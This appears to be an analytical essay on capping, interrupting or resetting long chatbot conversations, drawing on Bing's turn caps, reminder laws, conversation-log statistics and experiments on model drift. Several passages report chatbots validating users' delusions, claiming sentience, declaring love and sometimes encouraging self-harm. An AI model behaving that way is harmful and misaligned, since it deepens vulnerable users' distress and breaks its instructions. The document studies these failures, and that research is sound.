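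The same post contains a fairly good argument against a general turn cap. OpenAI estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A cap would interrupt everyone who has a long conversation, and the great majority of them aren't in that group. OpenAI could have capped only the conversations that its classifiers flagged, but losing the history could do the most harm in those conversations.

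Retraining is slow and hard to check from outside. OpenAI released its update more than five weeks after it described the problem. In that time, people continued to have long conversations with a model whose safeguards, by the company's own account, could weaken. Microsoft had imposed its cap within days of the first bad reports. OpenAI could also have imposed a high temporary cap, but would have had to weigh that against cutting off people in distress.

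### Conversations that Claude can end

In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end a conversation in its consumer apps. According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025), Claude may do this if the user explicitly asks it to, or if the user persists with harmful requests or abuse after Claude has tried several times to redirect the conversation and no hope remains of a productive exchange. Anthropic instructs Claude not to end a conversation if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

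Anthropic developed the feature mainly because it might benefit the model. The company is highly uncertain whether Claude has any moral status, but it wanted precautions that were easy to take in case Claude does. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic observed that the model tended to end harmful conversations with simulated users when it had the option. The company also considers the feature relevant to safeguards, but gives no figures for the feature's effect on safety.

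After a conversation ends, the user can't send more messages in it but can immediately open a new chat or edit an earlier message and continue from there in a new branch. Anthropic allows branching so that people don't lose important long conversations. Unlike truncation, which removes the oldest turns, branching removes the latest ones, so it's probably better suited to a conversation that has drifted. It also makes the ending less of an obstacle to someone deliberately trying to wear the model down.

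Unlike a turn cap, Claude's ability to end abusive conversations would not interrupt a student who spends 200 turns on calculus. Anthropic expects the vast majority of users never to encounter it, even when they discuss very controversial subjects. The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users* describes an attempt to trigger the feature that failed because the model kept chatting. This is only one attempt, but it is consistent with Anthropic's description of the feature as a last resort.

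The feature is much less suited to handling drift. It responds to a user who behaves badly, but in Kevin Roose's conversation it was the chatbot that kept declaring its love. The feature also relies on the judgment of the model in the conversation. If a long history has made that model less reliable, it may also be worse at recognizing that the conversation should end. A turn cap avoids this problem because a separate program can count to 30 turns regardless of what the model has written.

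### Character.AI's limits for minors

Character.AI, a startup whose users create chatbot characters and talk to them, announced on October 29, 2025, that users under 18 would lose access to open-ended chat with its characters by November 25, according to Fortune (2025). Until then, it would limit their chat time to two hours a day at first, then to progressively less. It planned to offer teenagers other activities, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

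Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported that the company acted under pressure from lawmakers and a series of lawsuits that blamed its characters for harm to children. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, lists the two-hour limit and the end of open-ended chat from November 25 in its guide to the service.

A two-hour limit is loose by the standards of 2023. At one turn a minute, it allows 120 turns, more than twice the daily cap of 50 that Microsoft first set for Bing, and a teenager could use all of them in a single conversation. The limit was in force for less than four weeks before the ban, and the company was reducing it during that time, so even if the company had published figures on how teenagers responded, they would be weak evidence of the effects of a permanent two-hour limit.

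The ban suggests that the company, or those pressing it, had come to see teenagers' relationships with the characters as the problem, and not just the time spent on them. A time limit reduces daily use, but a teenager can still return to the same character every day. Only a ban ends the relationship, though it also excludes teenagers who used the service harmlessly.

Both measures depend on knowing who is a minor. Character.AI introduced an age-assurance system with the ban to sort users into age groups. Two months earlier, Kate O'Loughlin, chief executive of SuperAwesome, a digital media platform for children, had told Axios that children will always want to use new products designed for adults and will find ways into riskier environments. A teenager who passes as an adult avoids both the time limit and the ban, whereas a turn cap that applies to everyone doesn't require knowing users' ages.

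### Reminder laws in New York, California and China

New York was the first of the three jurisdictions to put its reminder rule into force. The rule took effect on November 5, 2025, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, both at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice need not appear more than once a day. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, a summary by the law firm Manatt.

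California's governor approved a similar law on October 13, 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a notice that includes a reminder to take a break at least every three hours, but only for users the operator knows are minors.

China's rules cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. Five government agencies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the rules on April 10, 2026. They took effect on July 15, as Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirmed. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, goes through the duties article by article.

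| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must receive the reminder | All users of AI companions | Users the operator knows are minors | Users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction, in Latham & Watkins' summary |
| Interval | At the start, then at least every three hours | At least every three hours | Every two consecutive hours |
| Content | The user is not communicating with a human | Take a break; the chatbot is artificially generated and not human | How long the user has been on the service, plus a separate pop-up stating that the content is AI-generated |
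| Duty to end or pause the session | None in the reminder rule | None in the reminder rule | Time limits in a special mode for minors |
| Penalty | Up to $15,000 per day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, in a private lawsuit | Usually 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious violations or refusal to correct them; up to 200,000 if they harm life or health |

Operators can comply with New York's notice requirement by displaying a single sentence saying that the chatbot is not human. They don't have to suggest a break or pause the conversation, although the governor's announcement, which Flack Broadcasting published, lists the notice under the heading "Interrupt extended use". The notice may help someone who has started to believe the chatbot is human, but it seems unlikely to do much for a person who knows it's a machine and can't stop talking to it.

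The three-hour interval is also hard to apply. New York's law doesn't specify when one interaction ends and another begins, according to Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms. Suppose someone talks to a companion for two hours, stops for dinner and then talks for another two. If this is one interaction, the operator must give them a second notice after the three-hour mark. If it is two, neither lasts three hours, and the opening notice is required only once a day, so a single notice covers the whole evening and operators have a reason to prefer this interpretation.

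An earlier version of California's law would have required the opening notice and the three-hour notices for every user, according to a state Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. It would also have made operators take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging people to use it more. The final law contains neither provision. Dropping the rule on rewards may have mattered more, because that rule addressed a reason people stay in long conversations, while the three-hour notices appear only after they have stayed.

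The final law could still apply to much more than dedicated companion apps. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. It exempts bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. A general assistant with persistent memory could arguably meet the definition, since people use it for company as well as work.

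The Chinese rule sets a stricter interval, but it may apply to fewer people. In Latham & Watkins' summary, the two-hour reminder is one of the measures a provider must take when a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction. If that reading is right, a provider must detect those signs before the reminder is required. Under the December 2025 draft, two hours of continuous use alone seems to have been enough to trigger a prompt to take a break, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction*. Both accounts are summaries, so the difference could come from how they condense the rule.

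China's rules also go beyond reminders. Providers must give minors a special mode with time limits and periodic reminders of reality, and may not offer them virtual partners or family members. They must make it easy for any user to leave, and when a user asks to leave, they must end the service promptly and may not prolong the interaction to keep the user there. They must also let users delete their chat history. This optional deletion is the closest any of the three reminder rules comes to a context reset, since none requires providers to clear a conversation themselves.

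Evidence about the effects of these laws will be uneven. California's bill requires operators to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services and what protocols they have for suicidal ideation. The bill restricts the reports to this information, so they won't include session lengths or what people did after a reminder. Chinese providers must include usage duration in the safety assessments they submit to provincial regulators. The regulators could compare usage duration before and after the rules took effect, though the reminders were only one of many changes.

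### Interrupting the user and clearing the history

Reminders, time limits and turn caps have very different effects on the model's input. Suppose a 16-year-old talks to a companion chatbot at one turn a minute, with the message lengths from the recipe example, so the input starts at 550 tokens and grows by 300 each turn. It reaches 36,250 tokens after two hours, when a Chinese provider might display a reminder, and 54,250 after three hours, when California requires one. If the teenager dismisses the reminder, the next reply still draws on the whole conversation, including anything that has gone wrong in it.

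Character.AI's original limit would have stopped this teenager after two hours. But a daily limit doesn't delete the conversation. If the service keeps it and the context window is large enough, the next day's first message adds to the same 36,250 tokens. With a 30-turn cap and a reset, the input would never exceed 9,250 tokens, and the teenager could still talk for three hours, split into six sessions.

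A turn cap with a reset is therefore the only one of the three measures that acts directly on drift. A time limit that covers the whole account is better at protecting the user's sleep and schoolwork, because the user cannot get around it by opening a new chat. A reminder helps with either problem only if the user cooperates, and the people most attached to a chatbot are probably the least likely to do so.

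It's unclear how many people stop when they see a break reminder. The four posts OpenAI published between August and October 2025 all mention the reminders, but none gives a figure for their effect. The company could find out fairly easily by showing the reminder in a random half of long sessions and comparing how long people continued and whether they came back to the same conversation.

OpenAI's pop-up offers a button to keep chatting but none to start a new chat, although the company acknowledged three weeks later that its safeguards work better in short exchanges. Adding a new-chat button might make the pop-up more useful. People who want to continue could easily clear the context, and people who need the history could ignore the button. For someone in crisis, OpenAI would have to make sure that the new chat included information from the old one.

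The form of a reminder could also affect the chatbot's later replies. New York allows operators to give the notice verbally or in writing, and China allows it to appear in the dialogue or as a pop-up. A pop-up is normally separate from the transcript, so it isn't part of the model's input. A notice in the chatbot's own reply becomes input for later turns and could make the model slightly less likely to play along with the idea that it's human. This is speculative, and one sentence among 50,000 tokens may have little effect.

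Even a turn cap would be less effective on a companion service than it was on Bing. Companion services sell an ongoing relationship, and many of their users would object to a character that forgot them every half hour. An operator that added a cap would have a strong incentive to use persistent memory to continue the relationship across sessions, which might also preserve the same intimate tone or mistaken belief about the user.

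## Conversation logs: how many users a cap cuts off, and which

Most chatbot conversations are short, so a cap of 20 or 30 turns would interrupt only a few percent of them. But those few can contain a large share of all turns, and their users range from programmers in the middle of a project to people losing touch with reality. Logs are much weaker evidence of how much harm a cap would prevent than of how many conversations it would interrupt.

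### Microsoft's figures for Bing

When Microsoft introduced the five-turn cap, it reported that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures may use different units, because a turn contains two messages, one from the user and one from the chatbot. Fifty messages would be 25 turns if Microsoft counted both, or 50 turns if it counted only the user's.

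A spokesperson soon added that 90% of all sessions so far had fewer than 15 messages and less than 1% had 55 or more (Comeau, 2023, *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions*). If both sides' messages count, a session with 15 messages has reached about its eighth turn. So at least one session in ten ran past the six turns that Microsoft allowed by then. The true share was probably higher, because this estimate leaves out sessions of seven turns and the data include several days when a cap was already in force.

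The unit also matters for safety, because Microsoft had found that Bing could go wrong in sessions of 15 or more questions. The share of sessions that had reached that length was 10% if only users' messages count, and between 1% and 10% if both sides' messages count.

Microsoft didn't explain how it knew that people had found their answers. It may have inferred this from when they stopped, but a log can look much the same whether someone stopped after four replies because they got what they needed or because they gave up.

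### Conversation lengths on other services

Several public datasets allow a rough check of how many users a cap would cut off, and which. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) contains transcripts that people agreed to share in exchange for free access to OpenAI's models. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) contains a million conversations from a website where people could try 25 different models. Both date from the early years of chatbots, and many of their users were probably just testing the models.

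*Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (Deng, Zhao and Huang, 2023) analyzed about 88,000 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through a browser extension. It counts each message as a turn, so its figures have to be halved to compare them with the other studies' figures. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations from links that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity had made public.

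Two other sources cover narrower uses. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports on 4,000 conversations with customer-service chatbots, and *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) reports on one day of conversations on Chai, a companion app.

| Source | Conversations | Median turns | Mean turns | Longer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | OpenAI models on a free research site, 2023–24 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.7% beyond 10 turns |
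| *LMSYS-Chat-1M* | 25 models on a test site | 1 | 2.0 | – |
| Deng and colleagues | ChatGPT, shared by browser extension, to June 2023 | 3 | 8.2 | About 34% beyond 5 turns |
| Yan and colleagues | Five services, public links, 2023–25 | 2 | 4.6 | Some in the hundreds |
| *Screen Before You Serve* | Customer service | 3 | – | About 5% at 10 turns or more |
| *Rewarding Chatbots* | Chai companion app, October 2022 | About 5 | – | 1.2% beyond 250 turns, 0.1% beyond 2,500 |

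In the WildChat data, a cap of 20 or 30 turns would have interrupted fewer than 3.7% of conversations. A cap of five must have interrupted between about 4% and 23%, because a higher share would have pushed the mean length above 2.5 turns. The same cap would have interrupted about 34% of the conversations that people shared through the browser extension. People probably share conversations they found interesting or useful, which are likely to be longer than average.

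The means vary much more between studies than the medians do. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analyzed part of the ShareChat data, found a mean of 11.2 turns for Gemini, while Yan and colleagues found 4.9 in the full set. Zhao and colleagues give a mean of 3.5 turns for a similar number of conversations from the browser extension, less than half of what Deng and colleagues' count implies. Different ways of cleaning the data may account for these differences. A few very long conversations can also change a mean a lot.

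This problem is worst for companion apps. The tail of Chai's distribution roughly follows a power law with a slope of −1.8. A power law that flat has no finite mean, so a sample's average depends mostly on how many of the very longest conversations it includes. The researchers therefore left conversations of more than 100 messages out of their averages. This removes the conversations that matter most for a cap, though it may be reasonable for comparing chatbots. *PIPPA* (2023), a collection of chats with Character.AI's characters, has the same shape, with a median of 10 turns, a mean of 40 and a maximum of 11,491, though its "turns" may be single messages.

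### Conversations cut short and turns lost

The share of conversations that a cap interrupts can be a poor guide to how much use it prevents. Suppose a service has 1,000 conversations with the lengths in the table below. The numbers are invented, but they are consistent with Microsoft's published figures if messages from both the user and the chatbot are counted. Of these conversations, 90% have fewer than 15 messages, 1% have 50 or more, and slightly less than 1% have 55 or more. The mean is 4.1 turns, close to the mean in ShareChat.

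A conversation loses every turn after the cap. With a cap of five, for example, each of the 90 conversations that ran 12 turns loses seven, for a total of 630.

| Conversations | Turns in each | Total turns | Lost at a cap of 5 | Lost at a cap of 20 | Lost at a cap of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2 | 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 6 | 600 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 90 | 12 | 1,080 | 630 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 0 |
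| 8 | 100 | 800 | 760 | 640 | 560 |
| **1,000** | | **4,130** | **1,530** | **650** | **560** |
| Share of conversations cut short | | | 20% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Share of turns lost | | | 37% | 16% | 14% |

A cap of 30 turns cuts short 0.8% of conversations but removes about 14% of all turns. The share of turns lost is the share of conversations cut short (0.8%), multiplied by the average number of turns each of them loses (70) and divided by the average length of all conversations (4.13 turns). The share of turns lost is the larger of the two whenever interrupted conversations lose more turns on average than an average conversation contains, and in data like these they lose many more.

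Raising the cap from 20 to 30 also does little for the heaviest users, who still lose 70 of their 100 turns. If the eight longest conversations ran to 200 turns instead of 100, the cap of 30 would still interrupt 0.8% of conversations but would cut off 28% of all turns. Both versions fit Microsoft's figures, so we can infer very little from them about how much use the cap prevented.

In the real conversations recorded by the browser extension, a cap of five turns, or ten messages, would have interrupted about 34% of conversations and removed between 58% and 66% of messages. The range for messages is based on Deng and colleagues' counts of how many conversations ended within two, four and ten messages. Of the 1,449,998 messages in total, the cap would have left about 492,000 if every conversation was as short as possible for its length group, and about 605,000 if every one was as long as possible.

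These are upper limits on what users lose, because they assume that people stop at the cap. Many would open a new session and continue, losing the conversation history and some time but not the turns.

The share of *users* who reach a cap is also higher than the share of conversations it interrupts. If each conversation in the invented example had the same independent chance of being long, someone with ten conversations would have an 89% chance of reaching the cap of five at least once, and about an 8% chance of reaching the cap of 30. Long conversations probably cluster among certain people, which would lower both numbers. Even so, a cap that leaves 99% of conversations unaffected can annoy a fair number of regular users.

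### Programming, writing and other long work

Some of those users complained within days. On February 20, DaleRoss (2023) posted *Please consider increasing the number of interactions with Bing Chat* on Microsoft's community forum. The week before, the user had worked with Bing on creating a programming class and writing a script for a YouTube video. Neither was possible any longer, because Bing asked questions of its own and answering them used up the five turns. When the user started a new session and asked Bing to continue, it agreed, then suggested that it had been helping with something like a chocolate cake. The model had no access to the earlier session and had apparently made up a task.

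A limit of 16 turns sounded reasonable to DaleRoss, some of whose earlier conversations had taken more than a dozen, and the user doubted that anyone needed more than 128. The cap of 20 that Microsoft reached in late March would have been enough for DaleRoss. Another person in the thread wanted Bing to allow longer conversations for users who didn't abuse the model. That would have spared the programming class from the cap even in February, but Microsoft would have needed a reliable way to recognize abuse.

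A few forum posts can't show how common such work was. Microsoft hadn't typically encountered "long and intricate chat sessions" in internal testing, so it may not have known much about what people used long sessions for when it chose the cap.

Data analysis is a clearer case of long, legitimate use. *I Need to Find That One Chart* (2026) studied data workers' conversations with a chatbot, which averaged 29.5 turns, 22 of them involving code. The conversations consisted mostly of chatbot responses, so they may have had fewer turns as Microsoft counted them. Even so, a cap of five would have interrupted most of them, and a cap of 20 or 30 might have interrupted many.

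The same study found that data tables and insights typically appeared in the first 10% of a conversation. Losing the history is therefore disruptive, because an analyst who is still refining a chart at turn 25 may depend on a table from turn 2. Truncation causes the same problem, since it would drop that table first.

Other people have long conversations because the chatbot got something wrong. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) searched the LMSYS data for places where users commented on a reply, for instance to correct it. Conversations with such feedback averaged 5.5 turns, compared with 2 for the whole dataset. Part of the gap exists because users can't comment on a reply until the second turn. The feedback came at turn 3.1 on average, so a cap of five leaves few turns to fix a mistake.

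Some long conversations don't need their history, however. Deng and colleagues suspected that people with more than 700 messages in one conversation had not opened a new chat when they finished a topic. For them, a reset between topics would remove almost nothing useful and might improve the replies. Yan and colleagues used a language model to count the separate goals in each conversation and found a median of two for ChatGPT and Claude. A reset between two unrelated goals is harmless, but a turn counter is as likely to cut the conversation off while the user is still working on a goal.

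### Long conversations in which people came to harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the most detailed logs of harm for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. The logs came from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot. Many of the participants came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people in this situation. All the logs contained signs of delusions, which psychiatrists define as beliefs that don't change in light of conflicting evidence. Some participants believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or a new branch of mathematics, and others believed the chatbot was conscious and loved them. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

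The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, usually with GPT-4o where the researchers could identify the model. The researchers had another language model label each message for 28 kinds of content, such as a claim by the chatbot to be sentient, which appeared in 21.2% of the chatbot's messages. The labels are only moderately reliable, matching the majority of human raters 78% of the time on a test sample. The errors were mostly labels for content that the human raters didn't find.

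The median conversation had 14 messages, or seven turns, but the mean was 82 messages and the longest had 5,067. A cap of 20 or 30 turns would therefore not have affected at least half of the conversations. However, the median and mean together imply that at least 55% of all messages came after the 30th turn of a conversation, at least 67% after the 20th and at least 88% after the fifth. In the invented example, a cap of 30 turns removed only 14% of turns.

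So a turn cap would have interrupted these people's use far more than that of typical users, which is probably the best argument for a cap from the logs. But it may not have protected them, because they could have opened new chats, as most already did all the time. One participant had 984 conversations. A determined user can also put part of the history back after a reset. Participants devised rituals and coded messages to carry "their" chatbot from one session to the next and to check that it was still the same one. One asked the chatbot for a passage that would preserve its personality and pasted it into many new conversations.

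Forced resets could make things worse for some people. Moore and colleagues report that participants often feared their chatbot would be erased, and that this fear seemed to feed delusions about the companies that made it. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. Someone with such a belief might see an end-of-session message as another attack.

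A daily cap would have been harder to get around. The heaviest user exchanged 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 104 turns a day. Microsoft's first daily cap of 50 turns would have prevented at least half of them. Its later cap of 300 would not have affected this user's average day. Most of the other participants averaged fewer than 50 turns a day, but these averages don't show how many turns people took on their heaviest days.

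The chatbot's replies to people in crisis were inconsistent. Participants expressed suicidal or self-harming thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of its replies to these messages, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. The paper gives both 17% and 33% as the share of violent thoughts that the chatbot encouraged. These figures don't compare early and late turns, so they don't show whether a shorter conversation would have produced better answers.

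Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use*, studied a larger group with much less detail on each person. They analyzed 185 reports of harm that people sent to the Human Line Project about themselves or someone close to them. Clinicians found delusions in 55% of the reports, and in about half of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide. Both studies drew on the same support group, so their samples may overlap, and the second is only partly independent confirmation of the first.

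These survey answers don't include the length of any conversation. Only 23% of the reports mentioned intensive use, though people may not have thought to mention it. In the 64 reports that stated how long the person had used a chatbot, the median was 12 months. If harm builds up over months, the length of a single session may matter less than how often someone comes back.

The dates also suggest other causes. In the reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and that ChatGPT began drawing on earlier chats that month. Growing use of chatbots could also explain the pattern. But if flattery or memory was responsible, a turn cap would not have addressed the cause.

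### Length as a result of distress

In Moore and colleagues' logs, conversations continued more than twice as long on average after a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages, accounting for how far the conversation had already gone. Chatbots that declare their love may keep people talking, or people who are already lonely or infatuated may both talk longer and draw out such declarations. In the second case, shorter sessions would not resolve the loneliness or infatuation. The researchers state that they found only correlations.

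In 12 of the 14 logs with more than one conversation, the longest came in the first half of the person's history. One very long conversation may have set off the rest, but people may also have learned later to open new chats, or the chatbot may have made them do so once a conversation grew too long.

Researchers would need a comparison group to estimate the risk. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without signs of delusions, so we can't tell from their data how many equally long conversations did no harm. Researchers could label the about 38,000 WildChat conversations of more than ten turns in the same way. But *DelusionEval* (2026), which proposes a test for chatbot behavior linked to delusions, argues that general collections like WildChat don't capture the long conversations of vulnerable people. WildChat was collected on a public research site, which people are unlikely to use during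 a breakdown.

A cap also removes the evidence needed to judge it, because no conversation logged under it runs past the limit. Chai restricted users who didn't pay to 70 messages a day, and its data have a spike at exactly that length, from people who used their whole allowance on one conversation. *Screen Before You Serve* stopped simulated customers after eight turns, and 25% of the conversations ended there. In both cases, the spike roughly shows how many conversations the limit cut off, but not how long they would have lasted or what would have happened in them.

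Microsoft could have published the share of Bing sessions that ended at exactly five turns, and how many of those users immediately started a new session on the same subject. Together, these figures would have been a better measure of how much the cap hindered users than the share of people who found an answer within five turns.

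## Experiments on drift: how behavior changes as a conversation grows

Chatbots can drift in long conversations even when nobody is attacking them, but in experiments the subject of the conversation and the choice of model tend to matter more than the number of turns. Models drift only slightly when they help with code, and at least two models from late 2025 responded more safely to a delusional user late in a conversation than at the start. A turn cap would therefore help with some models and subjects but have no effect, or even do some harm, with others.

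### Weakening attention to the system prompt

The system prompt comes first in the model's input, so every turn puts more text between it and the next reply. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested whether models follow the system prompt less as this text grows. They had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight turns. One copy played the user, and the researchers tested the other. A typical instruction was to always reply in French. To check a given turn, the researchers replaced the user's message with a test question and ran a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1, for example by the probability that the text was French.

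In scores averaged over 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open model from Meta, gradually stopped following its instructions within eight turns. GPT-3.5 also drifted. Microsoft's cap on Bing was eight turns in early March 2023, so if Bing's model had behaved the same way, the cap would have allowed the whole decline.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention causes the drift. When a model writes a token, it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights were equal, the system prompt's share would shrink with every new token. In the recipe example, the 500-token system prompt makes up 91% of the input at the first turn and 3% at the fiftieth. The researchers tracked the system prompt's actual share of the weight in a smaller model, LLaMA2-7B, over 12 conversations. It stayed almost constant while the chatbot wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between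 turns. This suggests that new messages from the user weaken the system prompt more than the chatbot's own text does, which would be a reason to count turns instead of tokens. But the published curve is for only one of the model's many attention heads, each of which computes its own weights.

Attention and compliance fell together, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Changing the attention is a better test. The researchers did this by increasing the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^*k*, where *k* is between 0 and 1. For example, a *k* of 0.5 raises a share of 0.25 to 0.5. The chatbot then followed its instructions better in 16-turn conversations but lost some accuracy on a test of general knowledge. Weak attention is therefore probably part of the cause, although extra attention might also help if something else had caused the decline.

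Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked about as well, and better late in the conversation. An operator who wants a chatbot to keep replying in French at turn 16 can therefore try repeating the instruction before resorting to ending the conversation early.

### Imitation of the user and of earlier replies

Microsoft thought that Bing sometimes mirrored its users' tone. Li and colleagues found something similar when they measured how closely the tested chatbot followed the other copy's instruction, such as to respond with lots of joy. The chatbot gradually began to follow it, although it had seen only the messages written under that instruction. This is fairly direct evidence that a chatbot can pick up a user's manner within eight turns. But real users are rarely so consistent, and a model may imitate a copy of itself more readily than it imitates a person.

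The chatbot's own earlier replies may have an even stronger effect. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) modeled how delusional content passes back and forth between users and chatbots. The chatbot's consistency with its previous replies did the most to sustain such content, with substantially more influence than its tendency to mirror the user. Models can learn from examples in their input, and each earlier reply is in effect an example of how to answer this user.

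Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tried to interrupt this process in conversations between simulated users and a chatbot, mostly Claude Haiku 5.5. The model correctly criticized delusional claims when given them on their own, but affirmed the same claims in conversation. An instruction to be honest, given at the fourth turn, produced some pushback, but the model was affirming the claims again within a few turns after the user resumed the original line of conversation. Luthra suspects that the earlier validating replies outweighed the correction, but didn't test this. A test could keep the user's messages and replace the chatbot's replies with more skeptical ones.

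If Luthra is right, a reset has an advantage over a reminder because it deletes the bad replies instead of leaving them in place. Reminders may work well for a rule about language or format, but much less well once the chatbot has spent several turns agreeing that the user has special powers.

### Movement away from the assistant character

Developers train a chatbot to write as one character, a helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship program and others, measured how far models move away from that character. The researchers instructed three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to play up to 275 roles, such as a consultant or a ghost, and recorded the models' activations, the internal numbers they compute as they write. They subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average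 for the normal assistant to get a direction, which they called the Assistant Axis. They could then score any reply by how far along this direction its activations lay.

Three other models played users in 100 conversations on each subject, each up to 15 turns long. When the user wanted help with code or writing, the tested models drifted slightly but stayed within their usual range. They drifted much further from the assistant character in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. This happened with all three tested models and all three simulated users.

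The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on its previous position. If so, the chatbot drifts because the user's messages become more personal or philosophical, and a reset would help only until the user returned to the subject. The earlier conversation still matters indirectly because it influences what the user writes next.

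A change of subject can also bring a model back into character. In one test, Qwen had moved far out of character and was giving unethical advice, but it returned to its normal range after several requests for practical explanations. It then refused the next harmful question about half the time. Bing doesn't fit this pattern, because it went back to declaring its love after Kevin Roose asked about rakes, and his latest message can't explain that.

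Moving away from the assistant character isn't always harmful. When Lu and colleagues had Qwen play an angel or a demon, the two roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across 2,750 opening turns with different roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers at the next turn. Replies close to the assistant character very rarely led to harmful answers.

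The researchers therefore tried to prevent the drift by keeping the score from falling below a typical value while the model wrote. This cut harmful answers to role-based attacks by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of ability. It also improved the replies in their example conversations with delusional or suicidal users. Unlike a turn cap, this method lets the conversation continue, but only someone with access to the model's internals can use it.

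Requests for limited tasks, technical questions, edits and practical instructions kept models in character. Messages that caused drift included emotional disclosures, requests to write in a particular voice, and pressure on the chatbot to describe its inner experience. A turn cap counts both kinds of message equally, so it would interrupt data workers, whose long conversations are mostly of the kind that causes little drift. The cap could also come too late for someone in distress, who might receive a bad reply well before turn 20.

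### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift leveled off during a conversation instead of growing steadily as small errors added up. In one experiment, they asked models to rewrite a passage over eight turns in exactly three bullet points, with a formal tone and a word limit. Each turn added a conflicting request, such as to be more conversational or include a personal anecdote. The researchers compared each model's next-token probabilities with those of a stronger model, GPT-4.1, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

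The divergence, *D*, fluctuated around a fairly stable level for each model. To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

change in *D* = *a* + *bD*

The change is zero when *D* equals −*a*/*b*. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, *a* was 29.2 and *b* was −1.43, so this value is about 20.4. Dongre and colleagues interpret the negative *b* as a force that pulls the model back when it drifts too far.

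This interpretation is doubtful. If *D* just varied at random around a fixed average, *b* would be about −1 without any such force, because an unusually high value tends to be followed by a lower one, and the estimate for LLaMA-3.1-70B was −1.05. The results suggest that the divergence didn't keep growing, but eight turns are too few to show what happens at turn 30. GPT-4.1 received the same growing conversation as the tested model, so if both had drifted in the same direction, the measure would not have detected it.

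In a second experiment, models played customers of a shop or an airline, and the researchers reminded them of their goal at turns 4 and 7. The reminders lowered average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised another model's ratings of the replies from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5. This supports Li and colleagues' finding that repeated instructions help, though the models were playing customers, not serving them. In the rewriting task, reminders lowered the estimated level for the smaller LLaMA model but slightly raised it for the larger one.

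### What the shape of the curve means for a cap

How well a cap works depends heavily on whether drift keeps growing or levels off. Suppose someone takes 60 turns in total, starting a new session whenever the cap ends the old one, and each reset returns the model to its initial behavior. The table gives the average chance of a bad reply for four invented drift curves.

| Chance of a bad reply at each turn | Cap of 5 | Cap of 20 | Cap of 30 | No cap |
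|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise: 0.2% at turn 1, 0.4% at turn 2, and so on | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| Early plateau: 2%, then 6%, then 10% from turn 3 | 7.6% | 9.4% | 9.6% | 9.8% |
| Late jump: 1% up to turn 15, then 10% | 1.0% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| Improvement: 10% up to turn 5, then 2% | 10.0% | 4.0% | 3.3% | 2.7% |

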